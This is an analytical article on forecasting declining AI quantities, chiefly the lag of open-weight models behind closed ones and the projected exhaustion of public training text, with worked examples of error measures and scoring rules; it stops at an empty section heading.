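# Which things in AI are declining, and why forecasters rarely predict them

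## What counts as a decline and how a forecast of one is checked

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) cover AI systems and the economy and institutions around them, and the best known concern things that grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, describes a field occupied mainly with when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. Such forecasts draw on upward trends, such as the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Other quantities may be shrinking, and some claim that forecasters neglect these declines. Testing that claim requires a definition of decline and a way to compare forecasts with what happened.

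Five quantities are candidates for decline. One is the gap between open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay under their developers' control. This open-weight lag is the number of months since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score, so it is also the lead time of closed models.

The effective stock is the amount of public human-written text that developers can use for training, adjusted for quality and repeated use. Researchers count it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

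Oversight capacity is how much AI output people can check and how reliably they find its faults. Measuring it requires both the hours of review per unit of output and the percentage of known faults that reviewers catch.

The fourth quantity is the interpretability of newer architectures. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or check a model's behavior from the chain of thought or other signals. One possible measure is the percentage of bad actions that a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms. Some newer designs use latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps stay in the model's internal numbers and never appear as text.

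The last measure is the expert labor share, the percentage of expert work, or of the income from it, that goes to people. The work and income shares can diverge, so a figure means little unless it is labeled as one or the other.

Some of the five may turn out not to be falling at all.

### Amounts, shares, stocks and access

The simplest kind of decline is a fall in an amount, as when a lag shrinks from ten months to five. A relative decline is a fall in a share or ratio, and it can happen while the amount itself stays level or grows. Suppose experts in some field earn $100 million of the field's $200 million income, and some years later they earn $120 million of $400 million. Their pay has risen by a fifth, but their share has dropped from 50% to 30%. A forecaster who predicted "experts will earn less" would have been wrong about their pay and right about their share.

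Exhaustion is a different kind of decline because the stock need not shrink. People keep writing, so the amount of public text can grow every year and still run out for a developer whose next training run needs more than exists. The unused portion shrinks, and the natural forecast is the date when none will be left.

People can also lose access to something that still exists, as when a publisher blocks the programs that copy web pages or a company stops showing outsiders its model's chain of thought. A license or a change of policy could restore access within a day, which is not true of a stock that developers have used up. A forecast that combines the two kinds of loss will therefore be hard to interpret, whether or not it comes true.

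A decline in any of these senses can be good, bad or neutral. A shorter open-weight lag means that independent researchers get strong models sooner, but so do people who want to misuse them. Fewer review hours per unit of output may be harmless if the output needs less review.

### Direction depends on the unit

If the price of having an AI system do a task falls 75%, from $2 to $0.50, the number of tasks per dollar rises 300%, from one half to two. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere lists a similar pair of measures among the data that forecasters should collect: the computing power needed for a given level of performance, which falls with progress, and the performance that a given amount of computing power yields, which rises.

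So anyone who counts declines among AI forecasts can change the count by rewording the questions. The best protection is probably to choose the unit before counting, preferably the one people already use when they publish the quantity. Even then, the unit may be ambiguous. Sempere, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, points out that computing operations per dollar depend on numerical precision, and that the dollar figure becomes unclear when a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on the maker's chips.

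A measured quantity can also shrink because of the test used to measure it. On MMLU, a test of language models in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, according to Sarma and colleagues. As two models approach the maximum score, the gap between their scores has to narrow, regardless of how the gap in their abilities has changed.

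### A ratio worked through

Relative decline can be much faster than people expect. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI output doubles every six months while the hours people spend reviewing it stay level. After two years, output has doubled four times, to 16 times its starting level, so review hours per unit of output have fallen to one sixteenth of what they were, or about 6%.

Now let the hours grow by 20% a year. After two years they stand at 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times their starting level, and 1.44 ÷ 16 = 0.09. Hours per unit of output have fallen to 9%. In general, if hours grow at a yearly rate g and output doubles every d years, then after t years the ratio stands at

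(1 + g)^t ÷ 2^(t/d)

of its first value. To hold it level in this example, review hours would have to quadruple every year. The doubling time matters far more than the hiring: with output doubling once a year and hours still growing at 20%, the ratio after two years would be 36%.

In the 20% case, human review increases by 44% if measured in hours, but decreases by 91% if measured as a ratio of hours to output. Neither figure shows whether oversight has become worse. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on the size of the sample and hardly on the size of the whole, so reviewers with a fixed number of hours can still estimate the error rate as output grows, though they cannot find every fault. Whether the ratio is the right thing to forecast depends on which of these two jobs the reviewers have.

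### Forecasts and their relatives

A decline forecast is a dated, checkable statement that a named quantity will fall or run out. Many statements about decline do not meet this definition. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Example | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 70% chance that the open-weight lag will be under three months on December 31, 2028. | Yes, on that date |
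| Conditional projection | If no government restricts open releases, the lag will be under three months by then. | Only if the condition holds |
| Scenario | A narrative in which open-weight models catch up during 2028. | Not as a whole; dated numbers inside it can be |
| Target | Our laboratory will bring the lag under three months. | As a promise, not as a prediction |
| Warning | Unless someone acts, dangerous models will soon be free to download. | Rarely |

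*Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of OTexts' online textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible with all the information available, and goals as what one would like to happen. *Forecasts and projections*, from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, describes a projection as rolling past data forward on the assumption that past trends continue, without planned changes of policy. The regulator also cautions against using the past tense for such figures, as when a politician announces that "debt has fallen" because it is forecast to fall. The same mistake is easy to make when discussing AI oversight or training data.

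Scenarios are the hardest to classify. The *Annex I Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a scenario as a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. But according to the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, narrates month by month how AI might advance through 2027. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast", the one of many possible futures that he and his colleagues thought most likely. That makes it a forecast by the Data Distribution Centre's rule, and they have treated it as one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimated that measurable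 progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The group's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raises the figure to roughly 70–90%, but on a different test. It leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The update also makes the group's new forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This is defensible, but if governments slow development, a milestone that arrives late will no longer count against the forecast.

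Targets and warnings pose a different problem because they affect the outcome. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a baseline for the industry's roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". By contrast, if people heed a warning, the bad event does not happen and the warning looks false. One could instead ask what would happen if nobody acted, but, as Sempere notes, nobody can resolve that question once people have acted. An unfulfilled warning of decline is therefore weak evidence that its author was wrong.

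The definition also requires a named quantity, and a small difference in how it is named can change the forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

### Checking a forecast against the outcome

The simplest check is point error, the forecast minus the outcome. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the error was 10.5 percentage points. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, discussed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also guessed too high. They predicted 88% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. However, the AI Futures Project reports that the same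 respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

When a quantity falls, percentage errors can make a failure to predict the decline look worse than it is. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the actual value, while one that is too high has no such limit. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* lists this imbalance among the measure's drawbacks. Suppose a forecaster expects a price of $1 per task and the price falls to $0.50. The error is 100%. If the same prices are stated as tasks per dollar, the forecast is one, the outcome is two, and the error is 50%. The logarithm of forecast divided by outcome avoids this problem because inverting the unit changes only its sign.

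Ratios are unsuitable for measuring error when a quantity approaches zero. Dividing by values near zero produces enormous or infinite errors, as the tables in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* show. For a stock that may run out, it is better to score how many years early or late the predicted run-out date is.

Judging a forecast's error also requires a baseline, usually the forecast that nothing will change. This baseline can be hard to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* cites a 1984 study of 98 yearly series of consumer product sales in which the no-change forecast was as accurate as any of five other extrapolation methods. When a quantity is declining steadily, no change is also what a forecaster who ignored the decline would predict.

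Forecasters often give a range. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to software for scoring forecasts, explains that across many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. The forecaster was overconfident if they contain fewer, and the intervals were too wide if they contain more. A narrower interval is more informative as long as it still has the stated coverage. A single hit or miss proves little. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80% intervals for five unrelated quantities will catch all five only about a third of the time, and will miss two or more about a quarter of the time. It may be more revealing to check whether outcomes tend to fall above or below the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues describe a bias measure that runs from −1, when the whole forecast lay below the outcome, to 1, when all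 of it lay above. Forecasters who underestimate declines should repeatedly score above zero on falling quantities.

For yes-or-no questions the usual check is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that some quantity would fall, and then saw it fall, scores 0.49; one who gave 80% scores 0.04. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it punishes false certainty without limit. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe both as strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating an honest belief. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the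 expected score is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q.

The remaining term, q(1 − q), makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate averages 0.25 on questions that come out "yes" half the time and 0.0475 on questions that come out "yes" 5% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) works through a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster with modest skill only on the even questions scores about 0.1, which looks better. If sharp declines are rare, a forecaster could miss every one and still have a respectable average, so declines need a separate score.

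Many public predictions carry no probability, so graders can only mark them right, partly right or wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how bold the predictions were.

### The claim under test

The claim that forecasters neglect decline is so far unproven, and it combines two ideas that need separate evidence. The first is that forecasters seldom ask about falling quantities. A low count of such questions would support this only if there were enough declines worth asking about. The second is that forecasters who do consider a falling quantity expect too small a fall. Testing this requires comparing their forecasts for falling and rising quantities, because people who underestimate all change have no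 particular trouble with decline.

Forecasters can also predict a decline that never comes. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade.

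## Benchmark measurements: how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the open-weight lag in 2026 range from about two months to about eight, sometimes for the same model, and analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. They disagree even though the lag should be the easiest of the five quantities to measure, because most test scores and release dates are public.

### How to compute the lag

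The calculation starts with a test, or with an index that combines several tests. Next comes the closed frontier, the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by each date. On a graph it looks like a staircase, flat between releases and rising whenever a better closed model comes out. The lag on day t is the time since this staircase first reached the best open-weight score:

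L(t) = t − T(S),

where S is the best open-weight score on day t and T(S) is the day a closed model first reached S.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level 64 days earlier. On December 3 Kimi still led the open-weight models, so S and T(S) were unchanged, but t had increased by 29 and the lag was 93 days. The lag will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

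A graph of the lag therefore has a sawtooth shape, and the result depends on when one measures. Suppose a new best open-weight model appears every 90 days and is always 60 days behind when it is released. The lag then grows from 60 days at each release to 150 just before the next. Its average over every day is 105 days, but an analyst who looks only at release days will report 60.

A closed model that sets a new high score, however, doesn't immediately change the lag in days, because the date when the frontier passed Kimi's score of 337 stays the same. It does immediately widen the gap in points. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, 31 points more than Kimi. If closed models make a large jump, the lag in days will reflect it only later, through the time open-weight models take to reach the new level.

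These calculations also leave out models that companies have trained but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It puts the wait for Claude Fable at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If closed developers start holding their models back for longer, the measured lag will shrink without any progress by open-weight developers. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the recent figures, since GPT-4, the older model, had the longer wait.

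### Estimates from different tests

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For its October 2025 estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, it averaged the lag across the range of scores that both had reached since January 2023. For its May 2026 estimate, it averaged the lag on each day from January 1 to May 28.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from educational testing, in which models are the students and tasks are the exam questions. CAISI (2026) gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

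p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which puts 35 models on one scale. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed with open, but the two Chinese models in the table below have public weights. Over longer periods, the two comparisons can give different average gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That is about twice the average lag it found for open-weight models over a similar period, when some of the leading open-weight models were American.

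Two other sources cover cyberattack skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses short tasks and simulated networks. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an estimate from a separate cyber index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another Artificial Analysis measure, the Intelligence Index, to track the lag at each record-setting open-weight release.

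| Source and test | Date | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | October 2025 | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
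| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Reading down the last column does not give a trend, since the test changes almost every time the number does.

### Why one model gets several lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, trails closed models range from about two to eight months, depending on the test. According to yaroslavvb, it was 2.2 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the smallest lag in that series. DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of about two months. AISI found the model five months behind on short cyber tasks, and CAISI found it eight months behind overall.

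Developers choose which of their own results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. DeepSeek V4 Pro did very well on some of them, scoring 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92% for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6. But it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, and 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

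One likely explanation is that developers practice for public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can build training exercises that closely imitate a public benchmark, which is harder to do for a test they have never seen. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models also trailed by more on the private ones (roughly 8–10 months) than on the public ones (roughly 4–6 months). However, private tests can underrate open-weight models, because testers often keep the questions secret by running these models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower the score. This probably does not explain CAISI's eight-month gap, because CAISI ran the model on cloud hardware it configured itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

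The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher index score, its estimate of the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six.

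The choice of rule affects the measured lag most when closed models are improving slowly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, matched GPT-4 with a lag of about 16 months, according to a 2024 Epoch report that TIME covered. Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at release. In October 2025 Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model of its time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lag of zero. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 had 126 points, Llama 3.1 405B had 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 130. The best closed score had risen only four points in 15 months, so a difference of two points, well within the noise, could change the measured lag by a year.

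Much of the apparent fall in Epoch's estimates of the lag must come from the change of method. Epoch reported a lag of about one year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, but the 2025 figure is an average that starts in January 2023, so it covers the period in which the earlier report found a one-year lag.

### Whether the lag is falling

The best evidence that the lag has shrunk comes from cases where the same analyst measured it at different times with similar tests. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

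AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber skills even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and a model may stall through poor planning instead of poor hacking. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills resembled those of Opus 4.6, although its overall ability matched that of an older model, GPT-5.2.

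The fall in the lag that AISI measured may not last. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so the July figure doesn't show how long open-weight developers will need to repeat them. AISI regards the lag as the time defenders have to prepare.

Three months later, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months. That could be an early sign that the jumps are hard to match, but it could also reflect when the lag was measured. GLM-5.3 was already out when Cloutier and colleagues discussed it on August 21. If Epoch counted back from mid-October, when it published the estimate, nearly two of those months are time that passed after GLM-5.3's release. Epoch and AISI also use different tests, so their two estimates don't establish that the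 lag grew.

Other results suggest that the lag has held steady or grown. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of growth because the 90% interval around the earlier average ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks is stronger evidence against a shrinking lag. On both its public and its private tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since.

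The conflict is partly due to the choice of starting date. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out less than a month apart, but V3 has the longest lag in yaroslavvb's series, while R1 arrived only about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced this kind of reasoning. A trend line that starts with V3 will therefore slope down more steeply than one that starts with R1. Raschka's figures at release show no steady trend over the longer period: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

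Cloutier and colleagues argue that a single trend line is the wrong way to describe the gap, because the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era, this took about 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The idea of cycles is persuasive, but the halving is less so, because it depends on only three eras, the analysts picked the starting models and benchmarks themselves, and six months is well over half of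 8.5.

A private test also contradicts one of their dates. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. DeepSeek's updated R1, which had closed the gap on another group of tests, had improved on WeirdML but still fell short of o1. No open-weight model had caught up 11 months after o1-preview's release.

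Gaps in points are no better guide, because they narrow as both models near the maximum score, as on MMLU. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI once found OpenAI's o1 20 percentage points ahead of the best downloadable model. By spring 2026, CAISI found a gap of only six points, with GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90%. With both scores this high, the smaller gap is weak evidence that abilities have converged.

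The most plausible reading is that the lag has fallen on popular public tests since late 2024, but not on private tests since early 2025. Which tests matter more depends on how the model will be used. Public tests may be close enough to the work of a company that wants cheap help with routine programming, but they are a poor guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar tasks.

### A line that reached zero on December 3, 2026

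In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to open-weight models' shrinking lag behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, reports that the line reaches zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin then repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other tests the lag had grown moderately.

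An index can show a steep fall in the lag when the average of the benchmarks shows none, probably because the lag of an average score differs from the average of the lags. Suppose closed models gain ten points a month in coding and one point a month in reasoning, and open-weight models are one month behind in coding and nine months behind in reasoning. The average lag is five months. On an index that averages the two scores, closed models gain 5.5 points a month and open-weight models are 9.5 points behind, so the lag is 9.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.7 months. This is closer to the coding lag because coding scores rise faster. Dborin points out that a large part of models' total improvement had been in coding, where open-weight models had caught up.

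One additional release also moves the projected date of zero lag by half a year. In yaroslavvb's figures for the same index, a line from DeepSeek V3 (9.8 months behind in December 2024) to DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.2 months in April 2026) reaches zero in September 2026. A line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2 (3.4 months in June 2026) reaches zero in late March 2027. A straight line continues past zero, so anyone who believed the projection would also have had to expect open-weight models to take the lead soon afterward.

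On December 3, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Taken as forecasts, Dborin's line was three months too low and the flat average was almost two months too high. A no-change forecast repeating yaroslavvb's June figure of 3.4 months would have been the closest, missing by about ten days.

These errors are approximate because the indices differ. The Intelligence Index changes its component tests from version to version, and Raschka chose the Progress Index because it keeps models from different years on a common scale. The open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index could have been somewhat longer or shorter that day, though hardly zero, given the 31-point gap on the Progress Index. It would be unfair to count the miss against Dborin, who doubted the line from the start and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to measure model quality.

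### How earlier forecasts have done

For years, some people have predicted that this gap would widen and others that it would narrow, but few of these forecasts include a number.

In late 2024 TIME reported Epoch's estimate of a one-year lag and added, without giving a figure or a date, that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, with open weights. Meta did publish the weights, in April 2025, but Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.5 on Epoch AI's index, below the 136.2 of an updated DeepSeek-V3 released less than two weeks earlier. Most estimates for 2025 were well under a year, so the gap probably did shrink, subject to the change of method described above, but Chinese developers were responsible rather than Llama 4. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a stronger prediction in July 2024, when he wrote that he expected future Llama models to become the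 most advanced in the industry. That has not happened, and in April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, without public weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essays that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and that within a couple of years there would be "far more divergence" between closed and open models. That period ended around the middle of 2026. The *Situational Awareness* scorecard marks the forecast wrong because the best Chinese models were then about three to six months behind. Results on private tests fit the forecast better, since the lag on them has grown since January 2025, but they still don't bear it out. Even on CAISI's tests, which are among the least favorable to open-weight models, the American lead has tended to stay at roughly eight months.

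Critics were also too quick to judge Aschenbrenner's prediction. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…*, a post that criticizes popular scenarios for leaving out open models, said that the prediction was failing and that the gap appeared to be closing. Its evidence was Epoch's estimate that the gap was about one year, but a single estimate can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

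Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made the most detailed recent forecasts. In *What comes next with open models* (March 2026), he expected large performance gaps to appear as models moved into longer and more specialized tasks, whose training material is not on the public web. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* adds several predictions, most of which nobody can score yet.

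| Lambert's bet | When it falls due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American closed laboratories will clearly draw ahead | No date | Open |
| Chinese open-weight laboratories will run into funding difficulties | As soon as late 2026 | Not yet due |
| Those difficulties will show in their models' capabilities | 3–9 months after they begin | Not yet due |
| The US will slowly regain ground in the adoption of open models | From early 2027 | Not yet due |
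| Open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work | No date | Open |

Only the bet on closed laboratories concerns the lag directly, and the early evidence on it is mixed. AISI found a longer lag on its 32-step network attack than on short tasks, as Lambert's argument about long tasks would predict. But on Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, a shorter lag than Kimi K3's. Lambert also concedes that, surprisingly, the closed laboratories' lead did not grow in the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 on the benchmarks that Interconnects follows, even though they had far more computing power for training and research.

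## Projections from stock and use: public text for training

Forecasters have to estimate the stock of public text for training language models, because no benchmark measures how much is left. They then project how much of it the largest training run will use each year, and find the date when use catches up with the stock. Epoch AI first expected high-quality text to run out around 2024, and later moved the date to about 2028. The later forecast is hard to check because the companies with the largest training runs rarely disclose how much text they use.

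### How the model estimates supply and use

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI built the model for *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. The revised version first estimates the number of pages in Google's index. The researchers measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contained each of 100 words, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word occurs on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At about 2,000 tokens per page, that is roughly 510 trillion tokens.

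Two adjustments turn this raw figure into the effective stock. Filters that remove duplicates and poor writing leave 10–40% of web text. Models can also learn from several passes over the same text, though with diminishing returns, so repetition multiplies the usable text by at most five. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 306 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the revision, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

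For use, the model gives equal weight to two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from computing power. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND operations. For a given C, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, or N = D ÷ 20. Substituting gives C = 6D² ÷ 20, and therefore

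D = √(20C ÷ 6).

A training run with four times the computing power needs only twice the text. For 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the formula gives about 410 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training run to reach that size in 2028, their median date for full use of the stock. Their 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032.

Many developers overtrain their models, meaning they use more than 20 tokens per parameter, which produces a smaller model that costs less to run. Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, had 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the usual 20. Overtraining by a factor of five takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same computing power. Because use already more than doubles each year, this brings the date of full use forward by only about a year, to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text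 and would have brought that date forward to as early as 2025.

### The 2022 forecast and the 2024 revision

In the 2022 version, Epoch counted books, news, scientific papers, code and filtered web pages as a separate stock of high-quality text, which it estimated at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The median date for using up this stock was early 2024 under one projection of use and mid-2024 under the other, and both 90% intervals ended in 2025. For low-quality text, the medians were 2032 and 2040.

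Training sets grew to the predicted size at about the predicted time. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words at 0.8 words per token. That is more than the entire estimated stock of high-quality text, although some of what Meta used may not have met the 2022 definition. Yet developers still had plenty of good text.

The 2022 version was wrong because it underestimated the stock of usable text. It assumed that about half of a good training set had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Later research found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models can train on the same text several times without learning much less from it, which raised the estimate another two to five times. These two changes alone raise an estimate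 of about 10 trillion tokens to 100–250 trillion.

The effective stock of text depends on technique as well as on how much people write. A forecaster who assumes technique won't change will tend to predict exhaustion too early, as happened with some failed predictions of scarcity in other fields.

### Working out the crossing date

A simplified version of the model shows which inputs matter. Let D₀ be the largest training set at the start, S₀ the effective stock, g the yearly growth factor of use and s the yearly growth factor of the stock. The two are equal when D₀gᵗ = S₀sᵗ, so

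t = ln(S₀ ÷ D₀) ÷ ln(g ÷ s).

Suppose use starts at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and grows 2.5-fold a year, while a stock of 300 trillion grows by 7% a year. Use then equals the stock after t = ln 20 ÷ ln 2.34, or about 3.5 years. The table varies one input at a time.

| Stock in April 2024 (tokens) | Growth of use per year | Growth of stock per year | Years to full use | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
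| 300 trillion | 2.5-fold | 7% | 3.5 | Autumn 2027 |
| 100 trillion | 2.5-fold | 7% | 2.2 | Summer 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2.5-fold | 7% | 4.9 | Spring 2029 |
| 300 trillion | 2.4-fold | 7% | 3.7 | About January 2028 |
| 300 trillion | 2-fold | 7% | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| 300 trillion | 2.5-fold | 0% | 3.3 | Summer 2027 |

The growth rate of 2.5 is rounded up from the model's 2.4 and comes from O'Brien (2024), *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data*, an Associated Press report on the revision. O'Brien also reports that computing power was growing about fourfold a year. Under the square-root formula, training text would then only double each year, as in the fifth row.

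The 7% growth rate is the 2022 estimate for low-quality text. The 2024 version uses a range of 0% to 10%, partly because Google's index had shown no clear growth over the previous decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the loss of old pages may have offset the new ones, or that Google may be limiting its index's size. The choice of rate makes little difference here, because the stock would run out only about three months sooner even if it stopped growing.

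Errors in the estimated stock also have a limited effect on the projected date, because the formula uses the stock's logarithm. The top of Epoch's 90% interval for the stock is ten times the bottom, but the date moves by only 2.7 years between them. Epoch raised its estimate from 10 trillion tokens in 2022 to 300 trillion in 2024, which adds about four years. A sustained change in how fast use grows can move the date much more.

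### Comparing the forecast with disclosed training sets

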